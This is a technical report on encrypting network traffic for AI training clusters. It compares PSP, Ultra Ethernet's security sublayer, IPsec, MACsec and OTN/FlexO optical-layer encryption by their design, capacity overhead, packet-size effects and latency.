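Google began encrypting traffic between its data centers in the early 2010s, using software. The encryption took about 0.7% of the company's computing power, according to Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022) in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*. Google wanted to move the work to the network cards and, because different customers share its machines, to give every connection its own key. The cards had to handle millions of open connections and up to 100,000 new ones per second.

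Neither of the existing standards suited this. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, requires the operating system and the card to keep close track of each other's progress through a connection, and it does not work with transport protocols other than TCP. IPsec works with any transport, but its cards store the key and settings of every association. At 256 bytes per entry, in two directions, 10 million connections need

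$$256 \times 2 \times 10{,}000{,}000 \approx 5 \text{ GB},$$

which was far more than an affordable card could hold. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh also note that IPsec cards were designed for a small number of tunnels between sites, and that IPsec lacks support for a separate key per connection.

In PSP, the receiving card calculates each key when it needs it. The process works like this:

1. The receiving card generates a random master key. The PSP specification requires that nobody can read this key out of the card.
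2. When a program opens a connection, the receiving card picks an unused index and calculates a key from the master key and the index. It gives both the index and the key to the software on its own machine.
3. That software sends them to the other machine over a channel that is already secure, such as a TLS session.
4. The sending machine keeps the key in its ordinary memory and passes it to its card along with each packet.
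5. The sending card encrypts the packet with this key and writes the index into the packet's header.
6. The receiving card reads the index, calculates the same key again, checks the authentication tag and decrypts the packet. It can then forget the key.

The calculation in steps 2 and 6 is

$$K = \mathrm{KDF}(M_b,\ \text{index}),$$

where KDF is a key derivation function and $M_b$ is one of two master keys, with one bit of the index showing which. pkg.go.dev's *psp* (2026), the documentation of an independent implementation, describes a function made from AES, so a card can reuse the kind of circuit it already has for encryption. Its master keys are 32 bytes long, which means that two of them take up 64 bytes, no matter how many connections the card receives. The traffic in the other direction uses a different key, which the other card derives from its own master key.

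The card has two master keys so that it can replace one without breaking connections. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, the card usually generates a new master key every day and uses it for new connections, while the previous one remains valid for existing connections. Applications have to reconnect before the next change, so a training job that runs for weeks has to renew its connections regularly.

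This design has two drawbacks. Anyone who obtained a card's master key could calculate the keys for all the traffic the card receives under it, so the master key must never leave the card. A card that stores nothing about a connection also can't keep a replay window for it, so the transport protocol has to reject repeated packets, as TCP does with its sequence numbers.

A PSP packet contains, in order, the original IP header, a UDP header, the PSP header, the original transport packet and an authentication tag. The sender can authenticate the first part of the transport packet without encrypting it, so that it stays readable. Google uses this option to identify the application a packet belongs to, which it could not do with IPsec.

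By 2022, PSP in the cards was saving Google 0.5% of its computing power. It also tripled throughput for one-megabyte requests when combined with a technique that avoids copying data in memory, because the processor no longer had to handle the data. Google also wrote a software version of PSP so that machines with older cards could communicate with those that had newer ones.

Google's memory problem is less severe for training. In a ring all-reduce, each card exchanges data with only two neighbors. Even if a card had an IPsec association in each direction with 100,000 others, the table would need about 51 megabytes, one-hundredth of Google's figure. IETF's *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a July draft, nevertheless borrows Google's idea and proposes deriving keys in a similar way in the planned successor to ESP. Large computing clusters are one of its intended uses.

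### The security layer of Ultra Ethernet

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which networking and computing companies set up in 2023, has developed a transport protocol for AI clusters. Like RoCE, it moves data directly into another machine's memory, and it can deliver packets out of order. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), an overview by engineers from AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Microsoft and other companies who wrote the specification, describes a protocol that could run entirely in hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Ultra Ethernet* lists security as one of the protocol's four parts. The consortium published version 1.0 in June 2025. The latest version mainly corrects and clarifies the specification, according to the consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026).

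The security part, the Transport Security Sublayer (TSS), takes ideas from IPsec and PSP but is not compatible with either. It groups machines into security domains. *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, a Rambus article in Semiconductor Engineering, explains that a domain can correspond to one job or one customer, so two jobs on the same network can't read each other's traffic. IPsec can separate machines but doesn't distinguish between jobs.

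Domains suit training because the machines in a job form a single group, but they make nonces harder to manage. As on a MACsec link, senders that share a key can't rely on packet counts alone to keep nonces unique, so the protocol has to make either the key or the nonce different for each card.

TSS encrypts the payload and can authenticate the headers, but it doesn't encrypt the fields that switches use for routing and load balancing. The switches therefore need no keys or new hardware, and only the network cards have to support TSS. Rambus offers card makers two TSS engine designs for speeds up to 1.6 Tb/s.

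### What is available for RoCE

Software encryption would force every RoCE packet through the processor, which RDMA is meant to bypass, so the card or a device further along the route has to do the encrypting. The options differ widely in how far they support RoCE:

| Method | Where it runs | Available for RoCE? |
|---|---|---|
| IPsec tunnel | Routers at the edge of each site | Yes, with no change to the cards |
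| IPsec | Network cards | Yes, on cards that support it |
| PSP | Network cards | Not through Linux, which supports it only for TCP |
| TLS offload | Network cards | No |
| TSS | Network cards | No, only for Ultra Ethernet's own transport |

IPsec is the only one of these that operators can use for RoCE today without replacing the transport or writing their own software. *Network Security For AI/HPC* reports that IPsec is still used for RoCE and says that cards supporting both transports will probably need both IPsec and TSS. Such cards now have 400 and 800 Gb/s ports, and 1.6 Tb/s ports are expected next.

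NVIDIA's cards have had encryption circuits for years, but support for one protocol doesn't carry over to another. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes TLS offload in the ConnectX-6 Dx and ConnectX-7, which NVIDIA released in 2020 and 2023. The operating system runs the TCP connection, and the card encrypts outgoing data using a counter that advances in order. If TCP has to resend something, the software first sets the counter back to the right number. This mechanism doesn't apply to RoCE, where the card itself runs the transport and there is no TCP connection.

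"Security" in a card's description may mean something other than encryption. In Albertson (2026), *AI networking adds security*, an NVIDIA executive describes engines in the new BlueField-4 that collect data from memory and storage to help keep AI agents contained, which is a different job from encrypting packets at 800 Gb/s. AMD engineers helped write the Ultra Ethernet specification, but a card that supports the Ultra Ethernet transport would still need TSS hardware to encrypt it.

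PSP could encrypt training traffic that uses a transport other than RoCE. Gao and colleagues list it as the encryption method of Falcon, a transport that runs in the network card and mainly serves AI and scientific computing. An operator would need cards designed for both PSP and Falcon at each end, and would have to move its training jobs from RoCE to Falcon.

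## How does encryption in the optical equipment work?

MACsec, IPsec and PSP encrypt packets one at a time, so each packet needs its own nonce and authentication tag, plus some extra bytes. Optical-layer encryption works lower in the network stack, after the packets have become a continuous stream of bits on the way to the laser. The equipment divides this stream into fixed-size frames and encrypts the contents of each frame, regardless of the type of traffic.

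### The transport frame

The frames follow the Optical Transport Network (OTN) standards from ITU-T, the telecommunications standards arm of the United Nations. ITU-T's *Evolution of optical transport networks* (2025) describes a basic frame with four rows of 4,080 bytes. In each row, 16 bytes are mostly overhead (information for running the link, such as error counts and alarms), 3,808 bytes are payload and 256 bytes are available for error correction. At 100 Gb/s the equipment sends a new frame every 1.17 microseconds, filling the payload with idle patterns when the routers have nothing to send.

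*"In-flight" Encryption in Service Provider Networks* (2016), a Microsemi white paper promoting an encryption chip, explains how to protect this frame. The chip encrypts the payload and writes the authentication tag into overhead bytes that the standard had left unused. These bytes are always in the frame, so encryption doesn't lengthen the frame or the packets inside it.

The chip treats the payload as a stream of bits, so the method works for any protocol that OTN can carry. This includes InfiniBand, which some GPU clusters use instead of Ethernet and which MACsec can't protect. When the equipment puts a complete Ethernet signal into the payload, it also carries the pause frames that many RoCE networks depend on. The encryption also hides where each packet begins and ends from an eavesdropper.

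An OTN payload can also hold several smaller signals, each in its own container. *A protocol for Optical Data Unit service encryption*, a 2015 Bell Labs paper, points out that each container travels from end to end independently of the frames around it. A customer can therefore encrypt one container, and the carrier's OTN switches can move it from wavelength to wavelength without a key. An AI operator that fills whole wavelengths has less need to encrypt containers separately and can encrypt everything on the wavelength at once.

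### Nonce and tag above 100 Gb/s

Faster links use a newer and larger frame, FlexO, which carries 100 Gb/s. An 800 Gb/s signal consists of eight FlexO frames sent side by side, and the equipment encrypts each of them separately with AES-GCM and a 256-bit key. ITU-T defined the details in *Flexible OTN common elements* (2024), which Japan's Telecommunication Technology Committee adopted unchanged as TTC's *Flexible OTN common elements* (2025). The main parts of the frame are these:

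| Field | Size | Contents | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment field | 60 bytes | Pattern that marks the start of the frame | None |
| Authentication tag | 16 bytes | Result of the AES-GCM check on the previous frame | Receiver recomputes it |
| Key-exchange channel | 1 byte | Optional messages for agreeing on keys | None |
| Key index and cipher code | 1 byte | Which of four keys comes next, and which cipher is in use | Authenticated, readable |
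| Frame number | 8 bytes | A count of frames | Authenticated, readable |
| Basic overhead | 40 bytes | Status and management information | Authenticated, readable |
| Payload | 82,080 bytes | The client's data | Encrypted and authenticated |

The nonce combines a fixed identifier with the frame number:

$$N = \text{identifier (32 bits)} \,\|\, \text{frame number (64 bits)}.$$

The frame number resets to zero with each new key, and the user can set the identifier. If the eight frames of an 800 Gb/s signal had the same key and identifier, they would all use the same nonces, breaking the AES-GCM rule against reusing a nonce with the same key. Each frame therefore needs its own key or its own identifier, as does each direction of a link.

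Running out of numbers is not a concern. A FlexO frame takes about 6.2 microseconds to send, so even a 32-bit number would last more than seven hours, compared with five seconds for MACsec's original packet number on an 800 Gb/s port. Faster links don't use up the numbers sooner, because they send more frames in parallel.

### Products that only encrypt

Some optical equipment encrypts the data without authenticating it. Microsemi describes both AES-GCM and plain counter mode (CTR) as common. CTR is AES-GCM without the authentication tag, so the receiver has no tag to detect that an attacker in the path has flipped chosen bits of the payload. The attacker can recompute the error correction because it involves no secret. The attacker can also correct Ethernet's checksum, because it is a linear function of the data and the attacker can work out which of its bits to flip.

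A product description may not make clear whether the equipment authenticates data as well as encrypting it. "AES-256" gives only the cipher and the key length. Microsemi advertises its chip as certified under FIPS 197, but that is the US standard for AES and doesn't cover authentication. Altera's *100 Gbit/s AES-GCM OTNsec FlexOsec Product Brief* (2026) is more explicit, listing both counter-mode encryption and GMAC, the authentication half of AES-GCM.

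Even equipment that checks the tags may let altered data through. The tag of a FlexO frame travels in the next frame, because the overhead comes first and the sender can't finish the tag until it has encrypted the whole payload. The receiver must therefore either hold each frame until the next one arrives or pass the data on before checking it. TTC leaves the buffer for holding frames optional. Without it, the receiver can raise an alarm when a check fails, but it has already sent the altered packets to the router. MACsec discards bad frames, so a buyer who wants the same protection has to ask for equipment that holds each frame until it is checked and discards it if the check fails.

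Discarding a frame also damages more packets here than in MACsec, where a failed check loses only one. The equipment distributes an 800 Gb/s Ethernet signal across the eight FlexO frames in 257-bit blocks, so every large packet has pieces in all eight. If one FlexO frame fails its check, about 160 packets of 4 KB lose data.

### Encryption comes before error correction

A coherent module contains a digital signal processor (DSP), the chip that converts between the router's electrical signal and the light on the fiber. In the ITU-T design, an 800 Gb/s Ethernet signal goes through these steps before it reaches the fiber:

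1. The equipment corrects any errors from the short electrical path and recovers the stream of Ethernet data.
2. It divides the data among eight FlexO frames, adding filler to make up for small differences between the clocks.
3. It encrypts each payload and calculates the tags.
4. It interleaves the eight frames and scrambles the bits in a fixed, public pattern that helps the receiver keep time.
5. It adds the data for forward error correction (FEC), extra bits from which the receiver can repair errors.
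6. It modulates the light, so that changes in the light wave represent the bits.

The receiver reverses the order, so it repairs errors before it decrypts. If the sender instead added the FEC before encrypting, the receiver would have to decrypt a noisy signal. With one bit in 1,000 wrong, a FlexO payload would contain about 660 errors. Decryption would still work, because each error would spoil only one decrypted bit, which the FEC could repair later. But the authentication check fails whether noise or tampering changed the bits, so it would fail on practically every frame.

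This order also keeps keys out of regenerators, which very long routes use in addition to amplifiers. A regenerator turns the light back into bits, repairs the errors and sends a fresh signal. According to ITU-T's *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements* (2024), a regenerator reads and rewrites only its own part of the overhead and leaves the rest of the frame unchanged. The authentication tag doesn't cover that part, so a regenerator can process an encrypted frame without a key. If the FEC were applied before encryption, the regenerator would have to decrypt the signal to repair it.

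Encryption has to come before other kinds of coding for similar reasons. In *Physical Layer Encryption for Industrial Ethernet in Gigabit Optical Links*, Pérez-Resa, Garcia-Bosque and colleagues (2018) proposed encrypting the bit stream of 1 Gb/s Ethernet, whose line code turns every 8 bits into 10 so that the signal changes often enough for the receiver to stay synchronized. Encrypting the coded bits would destroy this property, so they encrypt the symbols before coding them. The line code has 267 usable symbols, and because that is not a power of two, XOR could produce values that match no symbol. Instead, they number the symbols from 0 to 266 and add a secret number to each, wrapping around to 0 after 266. Like OTN encryption, this adds no bytes, but an Ethernet signal has no spare overhead to hold an authentication tag.

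### From separate boxes to modules in the router

For many years, optical-layer encryption usually took place in a transponder, a separate box between the router and the fiber. The router sent it ordinary Ethernet over a short cable. Inside the box, one chip built the OTN frames and could encrypt them, and an optical module added the long-distance error correction and modulated the light. Lightwave's *Security Strategies for Data Center Interconnect* (2017), an article by a marketing manager at the equipment maker Infinera, reported that makers were also building encryption engines into the signal processors of such boxes, which customers could turn on with a software license.

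A coherent module plugged into the router replaces the transponder, and the module's DSP builds the frames, so no separate framing chip is needed. That leaves three options for encryption. The router chip can run MACsec before the data reaches the module, or the DSP can run either MACsec or FlexO encryption.

The DSP can in principle perform FlexO encryption, but an operator can't assume that a given module supports it. Many coherent modules follow the ZR formats of the OIF, an industry forum that writes interoperability agreements for optical equipment. ITU-T notes that these formats borrow the FlexO frame layout. But they cover only point-to-point links and lack some of the overhead for carriers' networks. ITU-T's encryption is optional even in full FlexO equipment, so a ZR module may use the frame without the encryption.

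### MACsec inside the module

Chip designers have instead begun to move MACsec into the DSP. Marvell's *Scaling AI Data Centers with 1.6T & 800G Coherent Pluggable Optics* presents two DSPs with built-in MACsec, one for 800 Gb/s modules and one for 1.6 Tb/s. Such a DSP has to find the Ethernet frames in the router's signal, encrypt them and add the MACsec fields. It can then pack the result into transport frames and apply error correction and modulation as before.

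Although this encryption happens in the optical module, it works on Ethernet packets rather than at the optical layer. It therefore protects only Ethernet traffic, and it adds up to 32 bytes to each packet, just as MACsec in the router does. A router that sends at the full 800 Gb/s leaves no room for these extra bytes, so either the router has to slow down slightly or the module has to hold it back. The router's software also has to support the feature, because the session keys must reach the module.

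Marvell (2026) argues that the module is the better place for MACsec because space on a switch chip is scarce and expensive. Operators can also replace a module far more easily than a switch chip, and some upgrades to built-in MACsec require taking the whole system offline. The argument makes sense for a switch without MACsec, since its owner could add encryption by changing the modules. It is less convincing for routers whose chips, such as Broadcom's Jericho4, already have MACsec on every port.

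Marvell says that plug-in optical modules can cut the cost of long-distance networks by up to 75% and forecasts that they will make up about 85% of the ports shipped for such networks by 2030. Both figures compare the modules with older optical systems and would be the same without MACsec encryption.

Public evidence for the announced features is still limited. Marvell has demonstrated an 800 Gb/s module running in both ZR mode and ZR+, a related mode for longer distances. In describing the demonstration, Marvell didn't say whether encryption was on or whether the module contained one of the new DSPs, and it gave no packet rate. Marvell says it is still working with partners to make switches, routers and other companies' modules compatible with MACsec in the module.

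### Why both ends often come from one maker

Before FlexO encryption was standardized, each maker had to design its own. Microsemi put the tag in reserved overhead bytes, but ITU-T keeps those bytes for future standards and forbids makers and operators to use them for proprietary purposes. If two makers chose different bytes or cipher modes, their equipment could not decrypt each other's frames. *Automatic Intent-Based Secure Service Creation through a Multilayer SDN Network Orchestration* (Szyrkowiec, Santuari and colleagues, 2018) therefore lists the need for custom hardware at both ends as a drawback of optical-layer encryption. Several of the researchers worked for ADVA, which sells such equipment.

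ITU-T has since standardized much of this. In 2021 it added security to its short-reach interfaces, as Lightwave's *ITU enhances G.709 Optical Transport Network standards series* (2021) reported, and the 2024 edition includes encryption among the elements common to all FlexO interfaces. Some parts are still open:

| Part | Standard | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Frame layout | ITU-T, partly reused by OIF | Overhead for carriers' networks |
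| Error correction and modulation | ITU-T and OIF, for certain distances | Makers' own long-distance modes |
| FlexO encryption | ITU-T | Whether a product has it, and which cipher it uses |
| Key agreement for FlexO | None from ITU-T | The whole protocol |
| MACsec and its key agreement | IEEE | Optional features |

The main obstacle to interoperability is the lack of a standard key agreement protocol. ITU-T specifies a one-byte channel in each frame for the protocol's messages but doesn't define the messages. TTC notes that the protocol may be specific to one maker if nobody needs to connect different makers' equipment. The authentication tag doesn't protect the channel, so the protocol also has to authenticate its own messages. The standard also permanently reserves seven cipher codes for proprietary use. Two products can therefore both conform to the standard and still fail to start an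 encrypted session.

If an operator on the scale of Meta, with 20,000 wavelengths between two regions, used proprietary key agreement, it would need matching suppliers at both ends of every wavelength, which covers 40,000 pieces of optical equipment. MACsec avoids this because IEEE has also standardized its key agreement. In principle, a module running MACsec at one site could set up a session with another maker's router chip at the other, provided the modules at both sites use the same optical format.

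## How much capacity does encryption use up?

AES-GCM doesn't change the number of bytes in the data it encrypts, so the capacity that encryption uses up goes to the headers and authentication tags around the data. Turning encryption off but keeping authentication saves no capacity, because the packets still have the same extra fields.

### The formula

If a packet takes up $s$ bytes on the wire without encryption and the protocol adds $a$ bytes, then

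$$\text{share of capacity lost} = \frac{a}{s + a}.$$

The size $s$ has to include everything that occupies the port. For an IP packet on Ethernet, $s$ is the packet's length plus 18 bytes for the Ethernet header and checksum and 20 for the start signal (the preamble) and the gap between frames. The smallest frame takes up 84 bytes, or 116 with MACsec, so the share lost is 32/116, about 28%.

Some comparisons divide by $s$ alone, which gives 38% for the same frame. That figure is also correct, but it measures the extra capacity an operator would need to carry the same packets. For large packets, the two results are nearly equal.

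### How many bytes each method adds

| Method | Bytes added per packet | What they consist of |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | 32, or 24 without the channel identifier | Security tag (16 or 8), authentication tag (16) |
| IPsec, transport mode | 34 to 37 | Security index and sequence number (8), initialization vector (8), trailer and padding (2 to 5), authentication tag (16) |
| PSP | 40 | UDP header (8), PSP header (16), authentication tag (16) |
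| IPsec, tunnel mode | 54 to 57 | The same as transport mode, plus a new IP header (20) |
| Optical-layer encryption | 0 | The tag travels in overhead that the optical frame already has |

The channel identifier is optional in IEEE's *Media Access Control (MAC) Security* (2018), but some products don't let the operator leave it out. The switch maker Extreme Networks provides a setting for it, while Cisco's implementation always adds the full 32 bytes of overhead, according to Cisco's *MACsec on NCS-5500*.

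The IPsec figures come from *The Use of Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) in IPsec Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Viega and McGrew, 2005), with the outer IP header added for tunnel mode. An IPv6 outer header is 20 bytes longer than the IPv4 header in the table. Even without an outer header, IPsec adds more bytes than MACsec, partly because each packet carries two counters, the sequence number and the initialization vector, while MACsec uses one packet number for both purposes. IPsec devices may also support authentication tags of 8 or 12 bytes, but shorter tags are easier to forge, and Viega and McGrew recommend using the longest reasonable tag.

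The PSP sizes come from the Linux kernel source code. The header also has an optional 8-byte field, which Linux does not yet support.

For optical-layer encryption, Adva Network Security's *Can you afford to operate your optical network without layer 1 encryption* (2024) advertises a "zero-overhead" mapping. This is accurate for the packets, but the fields for the tag, keys and frame number take up 26 of the 82,240 bytes in each FlexO frame, or 0.03%. An operator who already uses FlexO framing gives up that space with or without encryption.

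If an optical frame has no dedicated security fields, the security data has to go somewhere else. *Implementing GMP-Sec Using Stuffing Bytes to Provide Security over 400ZR*, a proposal for 400 Gb/s modules, describes the drawbacks of two existing approaches. One adds frames for the tags, so the line has to run slightly faster. The other overwrites overhead bytes, which can make it harder for the customer to manage the network. The proposal instead uses filler bytes that the equipment already inserts when the incoming signal is slightly slower than the frame's capacity.

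### Three packet sizes

A RoCE packet with 4,096 bytes of payload also has 44 bytes of IP, UDP and RDMA headers and checksum. With Ethernet's 38 bytes, it takes up 4,178 bytes on the wire. The table gives the share of capacity lost for this packet and two smaller ones, with full-length authentication tags and IPv4:

| Method | Smallest frame (84 bytes on the wire) | 1,500-byte packet (1,538 bytes) | RoCE packet (4,178 bytes) |
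|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec, 32 bytes | 27.6% | 2.0% | 0.76% |
| IPsec, transport mode | 28.8% | 2.3% | 0.85% |
| PSP | 32.3% | 2.5% | 0.95% |
| IPsec, tunnel mode | 39.1% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Optical-layer encryption | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The PSP figure in the last column is for a packet of the same size, since Linux supports PSP only for TCP.)

Real training traffic loses slightly more than the last column indicates, because the receiving cards return small acknowledgements, each about 86 bytes on the wire before encryption. If gradients flow in both directions and the cards acknowledge every packet separately, the MACsec loss rises to about 1.5%. It stays closer to 0.8% if each acknowledgement covers many packets.

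Encrypting twice, with transport-mode IPsec in the network cards and MACsec on the inter-site link, adds a total of 68 bytes to each RoCE packet, which uses 1.6% of capacity.

### From one port to two regions

On an 800 Gb/s port full of large RoCE packets, MACsec takes up about 6 Gb/s. Between two regions joined by 16 petabits per second, the lower of Meta's figures, the same share comes to 122 terabits per second:

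| Method | Lost on an 800 Gb/s port | Lost across 16 Pb/s | Equivalent number of 800 Gb/s wavelengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec, 24 bytes | 4.6 Gb/s | 91 Tb/s | 114 |
| MACsec, 32 bytes | 6.1 Gb/s | 122 Tb/s | 152 |
| IPsec, transport mode | 6.8 Gb/s | 137 Tb/s | 171 |
| PSP | 7.6 Gb/s | 152 Tb/s | 190 |
| IPsec, tunnel mode | 10.6 Gb/s | 212 Tb/s | 265 |

The 152 wavelengths would fill between two and three fiber pairs out of more than 300. An operator would hardly notice this in a single job, but it is a lot of equipment, because every wavelength needs a coherent module at each end. Leaving out the channel identifier would free 38 wavelengths at this scale.

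### What "line rate" leaves out

A router that encrypts at line rate can keep its outgoing port full of encrypted frames, but it can't fit a full port's worth of plaintext through an encrypted port of the same speed, because MACsec adds 32 bytes to each packet. This turns 800 Gb/s of large RoCE packets into 806 Gb/s, and 800 Gb/s of the smallest frames into 1,105 Gb/s.

Semiconductor Engineering's article on Rambus's 800 Gb/s engine gives a rate of up to 1.19 billion small packets per second. That is the rate before MACsec adds its bytes, after which the port can send 862 million per second. The higher figure is useful to a chip designer because the engine may have to accept frames that quickly in a burst, but an operator can't plan capacity around it.

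The article also gives three tests for such an engine. The engine should handle the maximum rate of small packets, run at full speed with every frame size, and accept frames back to back even while software is managing keys or collecting statistics. Its average speed doesn't show whether it passes these tests. In some configurations, the Rambus engine can encrypt 1.8 Tb/s internally, but the port still limits it to 800 Gb/s.

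When plaintext arrives faster than the link can carry it once encrypted, the router can store the excess in a buffer. With large RoCE packets, the extra 6 Gb/s would fill a 4-gigabyte buffer in about five seconds. The smallest frames would fill it in a tenth of a second. Once the buffer is full, the router has to drop packets or get the senders to slow down, for example with pause frames or the congestion signals that RoCE networks use.

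In most networks between sites, many machines send toward a link that can't carry all of their traffic at once, so the routers already hold packets in queues and signal the senders to slow down. Turning on MACsec is then like replacing an 800 Gb/s link with one of 794 Gb/s. Problems are more likely when an operator has matched input and output capacity exactly, or when MACsec runs in the optical module, which has little room to store packets.

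### When packets become too large

Every link has a maximum packet size, called the maximum transmission unit (MTU), and encryption can push a packet over it. The standard limit for an IP packet on Ethernet is 1,500 bytes, but data center equipment usually supports jumbo frames of around 9,000 bytes.

Ethernet cannot split a frame. If MACsec makes a frame too large for the equipment to send, the device discards it, as IEEE notes in the standard. The problem can be confusing to diagnose because key agreement messages and other small frames still get through, so the link appears to work until a job starts sending large packets. Operators can avoid this by lowering the size limit for unencrypted packets by 32 bytes, as Cisco's engineers did in their test with Equinix, or by raising the limit on the link.

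IP packets can be split, but this wastes capacity. A 1,500-byte packet grows to 1,556 bytes when a router puts it into an IPsec tunnel. On a link with the standard 1,500-byte limit, the router then has to send two packets, one of 1,500 bytes and one of 76, each with its own IP header, Ethernet header and gap. Together they take up 1,652 bytes on the wire, and splitting raises the share of capacity lost from 3.5% to 6.9%.

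The number of packets also doubles, which could overload a device with a limited packet rate. The receiving router has to reassemble the pieces before it can check the authentication tag, because the tag covers the whole packet. Losing either piece therefore means losing the whole packet. An operator can avoid these problems by making the machines send packets small enough to fit inside the tunnel without being split.

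For RoCE, lowering the limit can cost more than encryption does. RoCE payloads come in fixed maximum sizes, each half the next: 4,096 bytes, 2,048, 1,024 and so on. If a link is even slightly too small for a packet with 4,096 bytes of payload, the cards have to go down to 2,048, and every packet still has the same headers:

| RoCE payload | Bytes on the wire with MACsec | Share of capacity that carries payload |
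|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bytes | 4,210 | 97.3% |
| 2,048 bytes | 2,162 | 94.7% |
| 1,024 bytes | 1,138 | 90.0% |

Going from the first row to the second loses 2.6% of the port's capacity, more than three times what MACsec takes up. On a link with the standard 1,500-byte limit, the cards would have to use the packet size in the third row. The largest RoCE packet takes up 4,140 bytes as an IP packet, or 4,196 inside an IPsec tunnel. Jumbo frames have plenty of room for either if every device on the route accepts them, including any switches in a carrier's Ethernet service.

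### What tests have measured

Few published tests at 100 Gb/s or above compare throughput with encryption on and off. No independent test at 800 Gb/s appears to be public, so operators of the newest ports have to rely on manufacturers' specifications, calculations and their own measurements.

In July 2021, the test laboratory EANTC supervised a test of MACsec encryption that Juniper had commissioned. EANTC's *Juniper PTX Routers Core and Peering* describes how engineers connected two routers with four 400 Gb/s links and sent encrypted packets of mixed sizes over them. In ten-minute runs with 128-bit and 256-bit keys, each port reached 399.96 Gb/s, the same as without encryption, and lost no packets. The engineers left the remaining 0.01% of capacity for control traffic.

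EANTC counted the MACsec bytes and the gaps between frames as throughput, which is the only reason MACsec seems to use no capacity here. The frames in its standard mix average about 780 bytes, and MACsec added 24 bytes to each. If the encrypted test used that mix, MACsec took up about 3% of the capacity, and the links carried only as much traffic as an unencrypted port at 388 Gb/s. The test supports the claim that these routers can encrypt as fast as the port can send. But it covered only four encrypted ports on each router, while one of the routers has 24 ports and the other has 36 on a single line card. It also didn't include a run with only the smallest frames.

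A newer laboratory test measured a 200 Gb/s link with and without MACsec. Cano Aguilera, Rubio Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *First Demonstration of 200 Gbps Regime Line-Rate Quantum-Secure MACsec Optical Links*, connected two servers through NVIDIA BlueField-3 network cards. Some of the researchers work for NVIDIA, so the test isn't fully independent. They ran MACsec first in the servers' software and then in the cards:

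| Packet size | No encryption | MACsec in software | MACsec in the network card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Higher than with MACsec | 0.3 Gb/s | 2 Gb/s |
| About 1,000 bytes | 200 Gb/s | 5 Gb/s | 93.4 Gb/s |
| Over 8,000 bytes | 200 Gb/s | 13 Gb/s | 196 Gb/s |

With the largest packets, the card reached 98% of the link's speed. With 1,000-byte packets it lost more than half, although the bytes MACsec adds would account for only about 3%. The rest of the loss must come from the card or the software that feeds it. So a card that reaches nearly 200 Gb/s with MACsec can still fall short of line-rate encryption. A RoCE packet with 4,096 bytes of payload falls between these two sizes, so an operator would have to test that size separately.

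Software encryption is also far too slow for RDMA at 100 Gb/s. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) compared AES in a network card's data path with AES on a server's processor. Even with all 16 cores encrypting and decrypting, the processor used only a small fraction of the link's capacity.

### Chip area and power

Software encryption uses a lot of computing power. In a test by Cano Aguilera and colleagues, software MACsec's cryptographic work used 81% of the capacity of 64 processor cores, for at most 13 Gb/s of traffic. With MACsec in the network card, the load fell to 45%. At 13 Gb/s per server, an 800 Gb/s port would need about 60 servers at each end to encrypt its traffic.

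Dedicated circuits are much more efficient, but their makers' promotional material is vague about how much chip area and power they need. Semiconductor Engineering describes Rambus's 800 Gb/s engine as efficient in both respects but gives no figures. Its article on network security for AI clusters also gives none, though it names a "reasonable cost of silicon area and power" as a goal. An operator can measure the power used for encryption by running a router at full load and comparing its power draw with MACsec on and off. The chip area is harder to determine from outside because the encryption engine is only one part of a much larger chip.

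## Does encryption delay slow down training across sites?

A device that encrypts or decrypts in hardware delays each packet by between a fraction of a microsecond and several microseconds. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer in fiber, so one microsecond of encryption adds as much delay as about 200 extra meters of fiber.

Encryption adds too little delay to noticeably slow a job whose sites synchronize at every training step, provided the encryptor runs at line rate. The delay matters even less if the sites synchronize every few hundred steps. Lost packets slow training far more, and a faulty or badly configured encryptor can cause them.

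### Where the delay comes from

*Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (2023), a study of mobile networks, divides the delay at each device into four parts: propagation (the signal's travel time), transmission (putting the packet's bits on the line), processing and queuing. Encryption affects transmission and processing but not propagation. The change in transmission time is tiny, since 32 extra bytes take 0.3 nanoseconds to send at 800 Gb/s. The study also treats the effect on queues as negligible, but this holds only while the link has spare capacity.

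The minimum processing time is short. AES with a 256-bit key has 14 rounds, so a circuit that runs at a billion cycles per second and completes one round per cycle takes 14 nanoseconds. The receiver also has to wait for the authentication tag at the end of the packet before it can safely release the data. For a 4 KB packet at 800 Gb/s, this wait is 42 nanoseconds. Actual chips take longer because they also have to look up the key and move the packet through their internal stages.

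Optical-layer encryption can add a longer delay. If the receiver holds each FlexO frame until its authentication tag arrives in the next frame, the data is delayed by about 6.2 microseconds, the same delay as 1.2 kilometers of fiber.

### Published delays

Measurements of encryption delay are scarce, and the available figures differ greatly in quality:

| Method | Published delay | Equipment and date | Equivalent length of fiber |
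|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of the Ethernet bit stream | 192 nanoseconds per encryption module | 1 Gb/s prototype, 2018 | 38 meters |
| Optical-layer encryption (OTN) | Nanoseconds | Commercial equipment, cited in 2018 | Under 200 meters |
| MACsec | "No measurable" increase | Microsoft's network hardware, 2023 | No figure |
| IPsec | Milliseconds | Older equipment, cited in 2018 | Hundreds of kilometers |

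Pérez-Resa and colleagues measured only the first of these, on their own prototype, and took the OTN and IPsec figures from other publications. The IPsec figure probably describes devices without built-in encryption circuits, so it is a poor estimate for a modern router chip.

The MACsec claim comes from a Microsoft employee's answer to a customer's question about Azure, *Does Azure GRS replicate data securely?* (Vaidya, 2023). The employee gave no test results. Keysight (2021), a maker of test equipment, warned that MACsec can increase the delay through a switch.

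Because there is so little data on 400 and 800 Gb/s equipment, the calculations below use an assumed delay of 2 microseconds for encryption and decryption together. This is several times the prototype's figure for two modules, but less than the delay an optical receiver adds if it holds each frame.

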